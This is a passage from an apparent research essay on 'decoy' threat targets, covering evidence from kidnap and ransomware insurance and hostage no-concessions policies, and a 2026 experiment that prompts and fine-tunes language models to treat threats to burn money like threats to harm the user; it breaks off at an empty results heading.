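| What the policy covers | Target's loss if it concedes | Target's loss if the threatener executes | Target concedes when P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
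| Ransom | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Damage | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Both | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |

A representative with a working decoy behaves as in the first row. If its principal overrules it, the target behaves more like one with cover for damage, which is the kind of moral hazard Kovarik predicts. Ransom cover creates the opposite temptation, to pay too readily. Evidence that insured victims pay larger ransoms therefore doesn't show that people with decoys would do the same.

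Insurance differs from a decoy in two other ways. It moves the financial loss to the insurer but leaves the hostage in just as much danger, whereas a decoy is meant to prevent the harm. And people who buy kidnap insurance try to hide it, while a decoy is useless unless the threatener knows about it.

### How kidnap insurers keep ransoms down

Kidnap insurance began after the kidnapping and murder of Charles Lindbergh's baby son in 1932, according to *Pirates, kidnappings and ransom* (Henk, 2013). *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (Conversable Economist, 2017) describes the obvious objection that if kidnappers can find out who is insured, they will presumably target those people and demand enormous ransoms.

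Insurers try to prevent this partly through secrecy. A buyer must keep the policy secret (econlife, 2019). Moontower Meta's *Notes from EconTalk*, which summarises an interview with the economist Anja Shortland, says that even the insured person can't know about it. An employer can buy cover for its staff without telling them, so a hostage can't reveal the policy.

Kidnap policies also help because they are indemnity policies, which repay a ransom after the family or employer has paid it. The family still has to find the cash, so the kidnappers are bargaining with people who have limited money. This keeps the insurer's much larger funds out of the negotiation, although a family that expects its money back may still be tempted to borrow more and overpay.

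Insurers also provide professional negotiators, often former special-forces soldiers with experience of a particular type of kidnapper. They rely mainly on patience. Kidnappers want as much as the family can pay, and they release the hostage once they believe they have reached that limit. A family that accepts the first demand shows that it could probably have paid more. If its offers rise slowly, by smaller and smaller amounts, the kidnappers have reason to think the money is running out.

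Slow bargaining prolongs the hostage's ordeal, so each family and insurer has a reason to settle quickly. But Shortland argues in *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom* that quick, generous payments push up later ransoms and attract new kidnappers, which raises costs for every insurer. Suppose one such payment adds $100,000 to the cost of later kidnappings. An insurer with a twentieth of the market would bear only $5,000 of that, so it might well decide to pay.

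The solution she describes depends on a small number of insurers watching one another. In an article for SIOE, a society for economists who study institutions, she reports that about 20 underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, dominate the business worldwide and share information. Her *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* calls this a private system of governance. The system's most important task is controlling ransoms, because unusually high profits for kidnappers cause kidnapping booms and undermine the market for insurance.

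Argentina in the early 1970s is the standard example of what happens without such control. Left-wing guerrillas kidnapped company executives, and panicking firms cared more about getting them back than about the price. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* describes how this attracted more kidnappers and led to the highest known ransom in modern times, $60 million for Jorge Born.

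Private negotiators, by contrast, can settle most kidnappings for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria. This suggests that insurance need not cause runaway ransoms, but it doesn't show how insurance affects the number of kidnappings. The secrecy that protects customers also makes it hard for researchers to compare insured victims with uninsured ones. Many ransoms may be low simply because the victims' families are poor.

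*Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes* (Fink and Pingle, 2014) models a kidnapper and a family who both act in their own interest and know everything relevant about each other. In the model, a family that dislikes risk benefits from insurance as long as having it does not increase the chance of a kidnapping too much, which is the same kind of condition as the 82% limit above. Because the kidnapper knows about the insurance, the model's insurance is more like a publicly announced decoy than real ransom insurance is. The paper has no data on how much insurance actually increases the chance of kidnapping.

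### Laws against paying and reimbursing

Some governments have tried to make ransoms harder to pay. In 1991 Italy, which had suffered hundreds of kidnappings since the 1960s, began to freeze the assets of victims' families. This has the opposite effect to ransom cover, because kidnappers have less reason to take a hostage if they expect the family to have no access to its money.

Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but warn that it may affect how long hostages are held and how many die. In Italy, captivity was shorter under policies that discouraged payment, perhaps because kidnappers gave up sooner.

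Italy's long wave of ransom kidnappings ended, but that can't be attributed to the freeze alone. Criminal groups were also moving into the drug trade, kidnapping had become a political issue, and the police and courts changed how they responded. Because the law applied to the whole country, there were no exempt families to compare against.

Changes in prison sentences also make the freeze's effect on deaths hard to judge. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examined Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012. Deaths became more common after Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, and less common after it later increased the penalty for murder. If kidnapping already carries a very long sentence, a kidnapper risks little extra punishment by killing the hostage, who could identify him. Comparing deaths before and after 1991 would mix up the effects of these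 changes with the effect of the freeze.

Since 2015, the United Kingdom has forbidden British insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists. No study seems to isolate the ban's effect. It may have a drawback, because it keeps out the insurers who hold ransoms down in ordinary kidnappings. Shortland argues in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* that governments often take over in terrorist cases, have no clear spending limit, and often put speed before price. She writes that their multimillion-dollar settlements "reliably trigger new kidnappings". But terrorists also choose different victims and want things besides money, so the lack of an insurer does not fully explain the higher ransoms.

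### What insured companies pay to hackers

Ransomware attackers break into an organisation's computers, lock or steal its files, and demand payment to restore them or keep them private. Many companies have insurance that covers ransoms and lost business. King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* reports Shortland's view that insurers have controlled the ransomware market less well than the kidnapping market. Insurers paid the small early ransoms without question so that their customers could get back to work.

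The best figures come from the Netherlands. For *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues combined cases reported to the Dutch police with those handled by an incident-response firm, which helps organisations recover from attacks. The cases date from 2019 to 2022. Insured victims paid more often, and those who paid gave the attackers over five times as much:

| | Insured | Uninsured |
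|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Share who paid | 44% | 24% |
| Average ransom among those who paid | €708,105 | €133,016 |

Insured victims may differ from uninsured ones in many ways, so Meurs and colleagues adjusted for revenue, backups, data theft, the year and where the case came from. They analysed 382 attacks in two steps, first estimating whether a victim paid and then how much it paid. Insurance no longer made a detectable difference to whether victims paid, but insured victims who did pay gave about 2.8 times as much. (The text of the paper says 2.7 and the abstract 2.8, which is what its estimate implies.)

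If a decoy increased concessions by that much, the average loss per threat in the illustrative sum would be 5 × 2.8 + 0.5 = 14.5, compared with 10 without a decoy. But the estimate is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about 1.6 to 4.9 times, which includes the break-even figure of 1.9.

The comparison also assumes that insurance caused the whole difference. Companies that depend heavily on their computers are more likely to buy insurance and may also have more to lose in an attack. Adjusting for revenue removes only part of this problem. If insurance caused half of the 180% difference, the increase would be 90%, and the decoy would break even.

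Meurs and colleagues suggest moral hazard as an explanation, because victims may pay more readily when the money isn't theirs. But they point out that insured victims should then also pay more often. They suggest that partial cover or ethical objections may keep some of them from paying.

Their adjustment may also have hidden part of the effect. Insurers often bring in an incident-response firm, and victims who used one were much more likely to pay. The analysis treats using a firm as a separate factor, so its estimate of insurance's effect leaves out any influence insurance has through the firm. But the firms may not cause the payments, because victims in the worst trouble have the most reason to call one.

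In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) again used the Dutch records, dividing each of 481 attacks into stages, from the attacker's first offer to negotiate to what happened after payment. Insurance did not predict whether the victim negotiated, received a discount or paid, but when attackers offered insured victims a discount, it was smaller. This agrees with the earlier finding but does not independently confirm it, because the cases largely overlap.

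The later paper offers a better explanation for the unchanged payment rate. Many policies cover income lost while computers are down as well as the ransom, so they make both paying and refusing cheaper for the victim. This corresponds to the policy in the threat game that covers both kinds of loss and leaves the break-even probability at 0.10. Insured victims can still pay larger ransoms because they have more money available and less reason to haggle.

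### When attackers find the policy

Cyber insurance is hard to keep secret because the policy is often stored on the computers attackers break into. TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* reports on Meurs's doctoral research, which found that attackers search for insurance documents as one of their first steps after breaking in. If they find a policy, they demand a significantly larger ransom.

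This is a closer parallel to a decoy than kidnap insurance is, because the threatener knows about the protection before making a demand. But the attackers raise their demands because they learn from the policy that somebody will help to pay. A threatener who learns about the platinum sphere finds out what frightens Alice, but not that she has more money.

Attackers might also seek out insured victims, which would increase the number of threats. In *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this for RUSI, a British defence research institute. They interviewed 65 specialists in 2021 and 2022 and held a workshop with 49 participants. A member of the ransomware group REvil had told an interviewer that insured victims were "one of the tastiest morsels", but most groups break in wherever they find a weakness. Criminals who sell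 access to hacked networks usually advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue, and MacColl and colleagues found only one advertisement that mentioned insurance. They concluded that there was no firm evidence that attackers regularly target insured victims, although attackers sometimes used stolen policies as leverage.

They also found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay. Almost all their interviewees agreed that insurers do not tell customers whether to pay a ransom. Many policies require the insurer's written consent to pay. Insurers are supposed to give it only as a last resort, but few policies define "last resort", and one American broker had never seen an insurer refuse.

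Thirty of the 65 interviewees worked in the insurance industry, which has an interest in the answer. The researchers found some interviewees through earlier ones, who may have recommended people with similar opinions. The study is more useful for explaining how insurance affects decisions than for measuring how often it does.

*How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) found that people outside the industry also disagreed about whether insured victims were more or less likely to pay. Its model suggests that either could be true, depending on how long an attack interrupts the business, how much recovery costs, and whether the attackers have stolen sensitive data.

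The Dutch records can't show whether insurance attracts attacks, because they contain only organisations that criminals had already attacked. Researchers would need to follow insured and uninsured companies from before any attack. University of Twente's *Ransomware* puts the annual risk for large Dutch companies at 1.3%. To have a good chance of detecting an 82% increase in that risk, researchers would need to follow about 2,500 companies in each group for a year, and the groups would have to be similar in other respects.

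### Patience pays online too

Insurance for lost income may help victims resist paying by giving them time. MacColl and colleagues quote an employee of a recovery firm who had seen victims become less likely to pay if they delayed the decision by even a few days. In the Dutch data, longer negotiations also went together with more discounts and fewer payments.

Meurs and colleagues also analysed 237 published negotiations with 23 ransomware groups. None of the 43 conversations with ten messages or fewer led to a discount or a payment. Of the 22 with more than 100 messages, 86% produced a discount and about 45% ended in payment. Many victims in the long conversations probably intended to pay from the start and were bargaining over the price, so these results don't show that sending more messages makes victims pay.

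Kidnap insurers rely on negotiators who want a low ransom, but cyber insurers can't always rely on theirs to want one. MacColl and colleagues report that at least one firm charged a flat fee for negotiating plus a percentage of each payment. A representative paid this way earns more when its client pays more. Oesterheld's proposal for paying lawyers avoids this problem because the lawyers would lose money with every concession they made.

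### Backups and harder bargaining

Backups are a better test of Kovarik's objection than ransom insurance, because they reduce the damage if a threat is carried out but don't help pay the ransom. A company that can restore its files loses much less if the attackers refuse to unlock them.

In the earlier Dutch study, 11% of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, compared with 27% of those with no backups. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of paying for victims with recoverable backups were about one twenty-seventh of the odds for victims without any. Some of this gap may reflect the attackers' skill, since the most skilled find and destroy backups. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people bargain much harder when carrying out the threat would do them little harm.

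From late 2019, ransomware groups adapted by stealing files before locking them and threatening to publish them. Coveware, a company that helps victims of extortion, reported that 70% of the operations it tracked in 2020 included such a threat. Backups don't prevent publication, so attackers regained some of the leverage that backups had taken away. In the Dutch study, among victims who paid, ransoms were about 4.4 times as large when data had been stolen, after adjustment, but victims of data theft were not detectably more likely to pay.

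Threateners might abandon a decoy in the same way if its owner stopped taking it seriously. The comparison is limited because attackers had other reasons to adopt data theft, and because a backup, unlike a decoy, is supposed to make the victim refuse to pay.

### Fewer victims pay, but attacks continue

Payment rates have fallen sharply by one measure, but estimates depend on which victims researchers count. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that 28.8% of victims paid in 2025, down from 78.9% in 2022, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. *State of Ransomware 2026*, Sophos' survey of 2,158 IT leaders at attacked organisations in 17 countries, found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average for the past four years. A victim whose files are locked has more reason to pay than one facing only a threat of publication,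 which may explain part of the gap.

Coveware's *Adverse Cyber Extortions Are More Common Than Commonly Advised* (2026) reports that only 15% of Coveware's clients facing data theft alone paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. The average payment rose by 176% from the previous quarter, to $1,880,612, while the median fell by half, to $150,000. A few very large payments explain the difference, including some from law firms whose confidential records a group called Silent Ransom had stolen. A decoy could similarly fail if it reduced the usual concession but a few owners still paid enormous sums.

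Lower payment rates haven't reduced the number of attacks so far. In 2025 the number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by 50%, and the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000. Their total income hardly changed, so they earned about a third less per claimed attack. Criminals may exaggerate their claims, but low-cost attacks can also be worthwhile even when most victims refuse to pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira group attacks large numbers of mid-sized companies at low cost. Akira generally demands less than groups that pursue big companies, and its victims pay more often than average.

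A 50% rise in threats would not cancel the decoy's benefit in the illustrative calculation, since the average loss would be 8.25 for each threat the target used to receive. But this rise happened while victims were becoming less willing to pay, and nothing suggests that insurance caused it. It shows that the number of threats can change a lot for other reasons, which would make a decoy's effect hard to detect.

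Governments are considering stronger measures. The UK has proposed banning ransom payments by operators of critical infrastructure. Meurs and colleagues (2025) oppose a complete ban because it could ruin victims without working backups, and because criminals might make money from stolen data in other ways. They would rather tax or cap ransoms. With a legal cap, a victim could truthfully tell the attackers that it wasn't allowed to pay more.

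They suggest that insurers could also set a lower coverage limit for ransoms than for lost business, or make customers pay part of any ransom themselves. Both changes would make policies more like one that covers only damage, so insured companies would refuse ransom demands more often.

A ban limited to certain organisations would at least be easier to study than Italy's freeze. Researchers could compare attacks on organisations covered by the ban with attacks on similar ones outside it, before and after it took effect. They would have to allow for attackers who switched from covered organisations to uncovered ones, because this shift would make the ban look more effective than it was.

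## What hostage policy shows about refusing

A no-concessions policy is a public commitment never to pay or yield to hostage takers. The United States has had one since 1973 and the United Kingdom has a similar one, while several other European governments reportedly pay ransoms. Refusing to give in is the main alternative to using a decoy, and these governments' experience is the longest record of whether refusing prevents threats and what harm follows when it doesn't.

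### When a promise never to pay deters

The usual argument for refusing hostage takers' demands is that nobody will take hostages if there is nothing to gain. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to examine when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing. The government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects how likely a kidnapping is to fail. The hostage takers then decide whether to try. If they capture someone, the government either gives in or refuses.

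The payoffs in this table are invented to show how the game works:

| Ending | Hostage takers' payoff |
|---|---|
| No attempt | 0 |
| The attempt fails | −5 |
| They take a hostage and the government gives in | 10 |
| They take a hostage and the government refuses | 0, or 2 if they value the publicity |

If the government is certain to refuse and the hostage takers don't value publicity, they can't gain anything, so they don't try. If they see a 20% chance that the government will give in, a captured hostage is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to them, and they will make the attempt unless its chance of failure is above 2/7 (29%). The limit is the same if the government never gives in but the publicity is worth 2. If they see a 20% chance that the government will give in and also value the publicity at 2, the limit rises to 42%.

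Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list four conditions under which a government's promise to refuse concessions works. The hostage takers must believe the promise and gain only from concessions. The government must know in advance what it will lose by refusing, and its security must be good enough to stop kidnappings from succeeding. Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice.

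A government may break its promise not to give in because it doesn't know beforehand whom the hostage takers will capture. Suppose that giving in would mean a loss of 10, plus 40 in lost reputation. The government will refuse if that means a loss of less than 50, but it will give in if the hostages are so important that refusing would mean a loss of 100. In May 1974 Israel, which also had a policy of not negotiating, was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom gunmen had seized at Maalot. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly supplied arms to Iran to free three Americans held in Lebanon. Hostage takers who know that governments do this have a reason to look for more valuable hostages.

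Sandler and Arce suggest that only something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty could stop a government from breaking its promise to refuse. But even an unbreakable promise will not deter a group that gains from being refused. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who makes no threat if she expects a refusal, because she wants only the money, but a group that wants publicity or martyrs may take hostages anyway.

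### How the American policy began

The US no-concessions policy was originally meant to make host governments responsible for resolving kidnappings, not to deter them, according to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018). Jenkins has studied hostage taking at RAND since the early 1970s. When Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, the US held Brazil responsible for getting him back, and Brazil released 15 prisoners. The guerrillas later won the release of 40 prisoners in exchange for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador.

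In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this, he said the US would not give in to blackmail. Hours after hearing his answer, the group killed two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer became general US policy.

The policy has always bound only the US government, so families, employers and other governments may pay. In 1985 hijackers in Lebanon demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners in return for the passengers of an American airliner. Israel released some of them during the crisis and 700 more after the last hostages were free, while claiming that the first releases were unrelated to the hijacking. The US had kept its promise, but a hijacker could reasonably have concluded that taking Americans worked.

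### Whether refusing prevents kidnappings

Jenkins found little evidence that refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnappers. A database at the University of Maryland lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, more than any other nationality. The British came second with 149, ahead of the French with 143 and the Germans with 108, although France and Germany reportedly pay ransoms.

He adds that the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. Kidnappers took an average of eight Americans a year. If a new policy cut that to four, researchers would need about six years of data both before and after the change to have a good chance of detecting the difference. For a cut of 20%, they would need about 44 years on each side, with nothing else changing.

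Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They used a statistical model to estimate when the underlying rate of kidnappings changed, and examined how the rate responded to earlier concessions. They concluded that concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

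Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions in the cases they studied:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages slightly more often than for hostages from the countries known for paying. Some concessions probably came from other governments, and some from the secret arms sales to Iran. Even after 2001, the difference was only about 13 percentage points. The study therefore compares countries where kidnappers seldom won concessions with countries where they won them about twice as often. The last two rows are also not independent tests, because eight of the ten countries belong to the European Union.

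Brandt and colleagues estimate that, by mostly refusing concessions after 2001, the US and the UK avoided an 87% increase in the kidnapping of their citizens. They do not say that the policy keeps Americans safe. Jenkins accepts that the estimate may be right, and thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. But he thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than either policy.

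### What happens to the hostages

The clearest difference between countries that pay and countries that refuse is in how their hostages fare. For New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), researchers at the American think tank used public sources to collect 1,185 cases of Westerners whom terrorists, militants or pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The third row of this table comes from subtracting the American and British figures from the totals:

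| | Taken hostage | Murdered by captors | Share murdered | Share freed by jihadist groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% | 25% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% | 33% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% | 81% (European Union only) |

The contrast is sharpest among hostages whom the Islamic State (ISIS) held in Syria. ISIS released 14 of 16 continental Europeans but none of the four Americans. It murdered three of the Americans, and the fourth died in captivity.

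Refusal is only one possible reason for the difference. The US was at war with many of these groups, and killing its citizens was a form of revenge. A 2015 West Point study that Jenkins summarises found that jihadist groups murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other captors murdered 6%. The UK government's policy was the same in both cases, but the captors' aims differed. Jenkins suspects that some of the non-jihadist captors just wanted cash, which private parties supplied.

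France allows a comparison within one country because it decided in 2010 to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data, 12 came after a failed rescue that year. But some of those deaths resulted from rescue attempts, and France went to war with jihadists in Mali in 2013. The hostage died in 20% of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists. A country that refuses to pay has more reason to attempt rescues, so some of its hostages may die without anyone carrying out a threat.

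### Why the studies disagree

New America concludes that citizens of paying countries "do not appear to be kidnapped at disproportionately high rates", but it bases this on the number of hostages from each country, without allowing for how many of its citizens were at risk. Relative to population, kidnappers took about 0.7 Americans per million, compared with 2.1 Britons and 2.2 French citizens. Compared with the French rate, the American rate suggests that refusing to pay works, while the British rate suggests that it makes no difference. Neither rate is a good guide, because they don't account for how many people from each country live and work in dangerous places.

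Kidnappers often don't choose their victims by nationality. The University of Wollongong's *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that they take whoever is easy to capture and decide later what to do with them. Criminal gangs also sell hostages to terrorist groups. In such cases, a government's policy can't affect who gets kidnapped, although it may affect who comes home. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, points to evidence that kidnappers are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but calls it largely anecdotal.

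When kidnappers take whoever is nearest, paying a ransom for one hostage puts travellers of every nationality at greater risk. Brandt and colleagues could then be right that concessions encourage kidnapping, even though New America finds no clear difference between nationalities. In that case, all countries share the benefit of refusing, while the refusing country's own hostages suffer most of the harm. Kidnap insurers face a similar problem when one of them overpays.

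Unreported payments affect both kinds of study. Governments that pay usually deny it, and families that settle quickly may never report the kidnapping. If researchers record paid cases as refusals, concessions will probably appear to matter less than they do. Unreported kidnappings would make paying countries look safer than they are. Even with better records, Brandt and colleagues could mistake some effects of a group's growing strength for effects of concessions, because a group that is growing stronger will probably take more hostages and win more concessions.

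Refusing demands is also a weaker deterrent because hostage-takers can benefit from publicity. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) notes that terrorists benefited from the alarm and political crises they caused even when governments rejected their demands. Some groups make demands they expect a government to refuse, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

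### Whether refusing saves lives

Even if Brandt and colleagues are right, refusing may lead to more deaths than it prevents. The West Point study found that jihadist groups murdered 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Suppose they take 100 people from a country that refuses and murder 47 of them. If conceding led to 87% more kidnappings but lowered the murder rate to 12%, they would take 187 people and murder about 22. Kidnappings would have to almost quadruple before conceding led to as many deaths as refusing.

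This assumes that the policy explains the whole difference in murder rates, which is unlikely. If conceding lowered the rate only to 25%, about 47 people would die under either policy. On these figures, refusing saves lives only if the policy accounts for less than about 62% of the difference. No one knows whether it does. The 87% estimate also covers other kidnappers as well as jihadists.

The calculation also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins estimates that Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, whereas Argentina's could raise more than that with a single kidnapping. Ransoms may matter less to a large organisation. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* puts them at no more than 4% of ISIS's income in 2014.

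### When a state takes the hostages

The US has been more willing to bargain with governments that imprison its citizens. In December 2022 it released the arms dealer Viktor Bout for the basketball player Brittney Griner, whom Russia had jailed over a small amount of cannabis oil. In August 2024 Germany released Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence for murder, in a larger exchange that freed the American reporter Evan Gershkovich from Russia. The US has long exchanged prisoners of war, and Jenkins explains that its policy was never meant to prevent this. It gave up Taliban prisoners for a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. Swapping a convicted criminal for a civilian whom a government arrested to bargain with is closer to paying a ransom.

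Such a government differs from most kidnappers in ways that make refusing less effective. It usually knows a prisoner's nationality before making an arrest, so it can choose people whose governments make deals. It can also carry out its threat with little effort by leaving the prisoner in jail.

In September 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the US label a country a "state sponsor of wrongful detention", and Congress later passed the Countering Wrongful Detention Act. The State Department applied the label first to Iran, in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Iran Designated as a State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention* (2026), and then to Afghanistan on 9 March 2026. The label can lead to sanctions, export controls and limits on travel by Americans, according to CBS News' *Trump administration designates Afghanistan as a state sponsor of wrongful detention*.

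Sanctions penalise hostage-taking itself, so they could help most where refusal is the weakest deterrent. Suppose the threatener loses 3 whenever it detains someone, whatever happens next. If it stands to gain 10 and would lose only 1 by carrying out the threat, it is deterred when it thinks refusal is at least 64% likely, compared with 91% without sanctions. If the US lifts the sanctions once the prisoner is free, a threatener that gets what it wants avoids the penalty, and the threshold rises to 71%. When the US labelled Afghanistan, it demanded the release of two Americans and a commitment to end "hostage diplomacy", according to Arab News' *US designates Afghanistan as ‘state sponsor of wrongful detention’* (2026). Lifting the penalties in return for the release, without that commitment, would give the Taliban less reason to avoid the next arrest.

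Travel limits work differently, by leaving a hostile government fewer Americans to arrest. They are closer to Yudkowsky's preference for removing what threateners could target.

It is too early to judge the new measures, and Iran will be a particularly poor test. DW reports that Iran received the label on 27 February 2026, a day before the US and Israel attacked it, so any later change in how it treats American prisoners could be a result of the war.

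The US also labels individual prisoners as wrongfully detained. In August 2026 it did so for Min Zin, an American scholar of Myanmar whom China had arrested in June and accused of endangering national security. AsiaOne's *US designates American held by China as wrongfully detained* (2026) reports that the label makes securing his release a top US priority. This may help him, but it also shows his captors how much the US wants him back.

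### What a decoy could add to refusing

A government can't give a hostage taker a harmless substitute for a person. But the record of no-concessions policies helps to show which threats a decoy might absorb when a target refuses to give in. Jenkins gives three reasons why kidnappers may not be deterred, and a decoy would help with only one of them:

| Why the promise doesn't deter the threatener | Would a decoy absorb the threat? |
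|---|---|
| It has never heard of the promise | Probably not, since it is unlikely to have heard of the decoy either |
| It thinks the target will give in after all | Possibly, if it expects the target to take the decoy just as seriously |
| It wants publicity, revenge or a killing | No, because it wants to do real harm |

The third row matters a great deal in the hostage data, because ISIS, its predecessors and al-Qaeda committed at least 16 of the 41 murders of Americans that New America counted. The worse outcomes for American hostages therefore overstate the harm a decoy could prevent. Decoys are better suited to threateners whose only aim is the concession, as might be true of a commercial rival's AI system.

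For threateners in the second row, a decoy could make refusing less harmful when they misjudge the target. It might also make the promise to refuse easier to keep. In Lapan and Sandler's game, a government gives in when the hostage is too valuable to lose. If refusing does no real damage, no threat is serious enough to make the principal break that promise.

However, a decoy makes the promise more believable only if the principal can overrule a representative that fears the decoy, and threateners who expect the principal to do so will ignore the decoy. It is therefore hard for one decoy both to make the promise more believable and to absorb the harm when the promise fails.

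A decoy does have an advantage for third parties. When Argentina's government refused to bargain with guerrillas, the guerrillas kidnapped company executives instead, and Jenkins says the refusal diverted kidnappers rather than deterring them. Sandler and Arce make a similar point about security spending, which can push attacks from one country to another and lead governments to compete to protect themselves. A threatener who accepts a decoy still threatens the same target, so the threat doesn't shift to anyone else.

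Better records would show how much harm a decoy could absorb. Jenkins recommends a database of abductions that covers demands, negotiations, settlements and outcomes, much of which only private consultants now hold. The most useful details for judging decoys would be whether the captors knew their victim's nationality beforehand, whom they asked for a concession, and whether they seriously tried to get it. Many captors might have accepted a substitute if they mostly kill hostages after real negotiations break down, but a decoy would have made little difference if they mostly kill without seriously negotiating.

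Researchers could also compare people of different nationalities whom the same group captured together. Such hostages were equally easy to capture, so differences in what happened to them would have to come from later decisions. It would still be hard to separate the effect of a country's policy from the captors' hatred of that country. The best cases would involve captors who wanted only money and had no quarrel with any of the governments.

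## Whether an AI system can be given a decoy goal

AI developers have some control over what their systems react to. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what seems to be the first experiment on decoy goals. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to threats to harm the user.

### Three threats to a restaurant

The researchers had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, David runs a popular local restaurant. A fraudulent company called ScamCo offers him a listing in its business directory for a large fee, and he declines. He knows roughly what ScamCo would have to spend to spread damaging rumours about him. A ScamCo representative then phones and makes one of three threats:

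| Kind of threat | What ScamCo will do unless David pays | How a model with a working decoy should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Spend money on spreading rumours | Give in as often as it did before |
| Decoy | Burn the same amount of its own money | Give in as often as it used to give in to the original threat |
| Pointless | Spend the money on something nobody cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas | Give in no more often than before |

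The pointless threats help identify models that would give in to any threat. Such a model would respond the same way to threats to burn money and threats to spread rumours, but only because it would give in regardless of what ScamCo threatened to do.

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the researchers collected 20 answers to each threat and compared how often the model gave in. Even if a model gives in half the time to both threats, chance will typically make the two sets of 20 answers differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore squared the difference in each scenario, subtracted the amount that chance would produce on average, and took the mean over all scenarios.

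### Finding behaviour worth copying

Early trials went wrong in two opposite ways. Some models never gave in to any threat, which makes a decoy trivial to add, because refusing both original and pointless threats counts as a perfect match. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to original ones, even without a decoy. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this second problem comes from the models' training text. People rarely write about pointless threats, so if a character threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the other character probably has some reason to mind.

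To get more varied behaviour, the researchers gave each model detailed instructions to act only for its user, always give in to highly effective threats, and never give in to threats that don't harm the user. The experiment therefore doesn't show how these models respond to threats without such instructions.

The model's ordinary instructions may also have made it harder to add a decoy with a prompt. Burning money does the user no harm, so those instructions called for ignoring a threat to burn it, while the decoy required the model to take that threat seriously. The decoy prompt specified that its own instructions took priority, but the model still had to reconcile the two.

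### Four ways to add the decoy

The simplest method was to prompt the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of its own money exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 on harming the user, and to ignore this rule in every other situation. The prompt also included short examples of messages to which the rule did or didn't apply.

The researchers decided against including complete example answers in the prompt. If a model normally gives in to a threat a quarter of the time, one example can't teach it to give in at the same rate when the threat targets the decoy. The prompt might need four answers to the same threat, one giving in and three refusing, and each model might need a different set.

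In another method, which has three steps, the model detects a decoy threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat and answers the rewritten version. The model uses a checklist to detect the decoy threat, and the rewritten threat must cost the threatener as much to carry out as the original. In one example, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless her publisher adds $300,000 to her promotion budget. In the rewritten version, she threatens to leave the publisher, which would cost her $500,000.

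In a variant of this method, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to act as the translator, training it further on 71 of the scenarios and keeping 30 for testing. The fine-tuned translator no longer needed worked examples in its prompt.

The last method was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 to respond to decoy threats directly, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. The most successful version trained the model to answer each decoy threat as it had answered the matching original threat. The model thus learned to respond to threats to burn money with reasoning that never mentioned burning money. Training on answers from the stronger GPT-4 worked less well, and training on yes-or-no answers without reasoning worked poorly.

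### How well the methods worked

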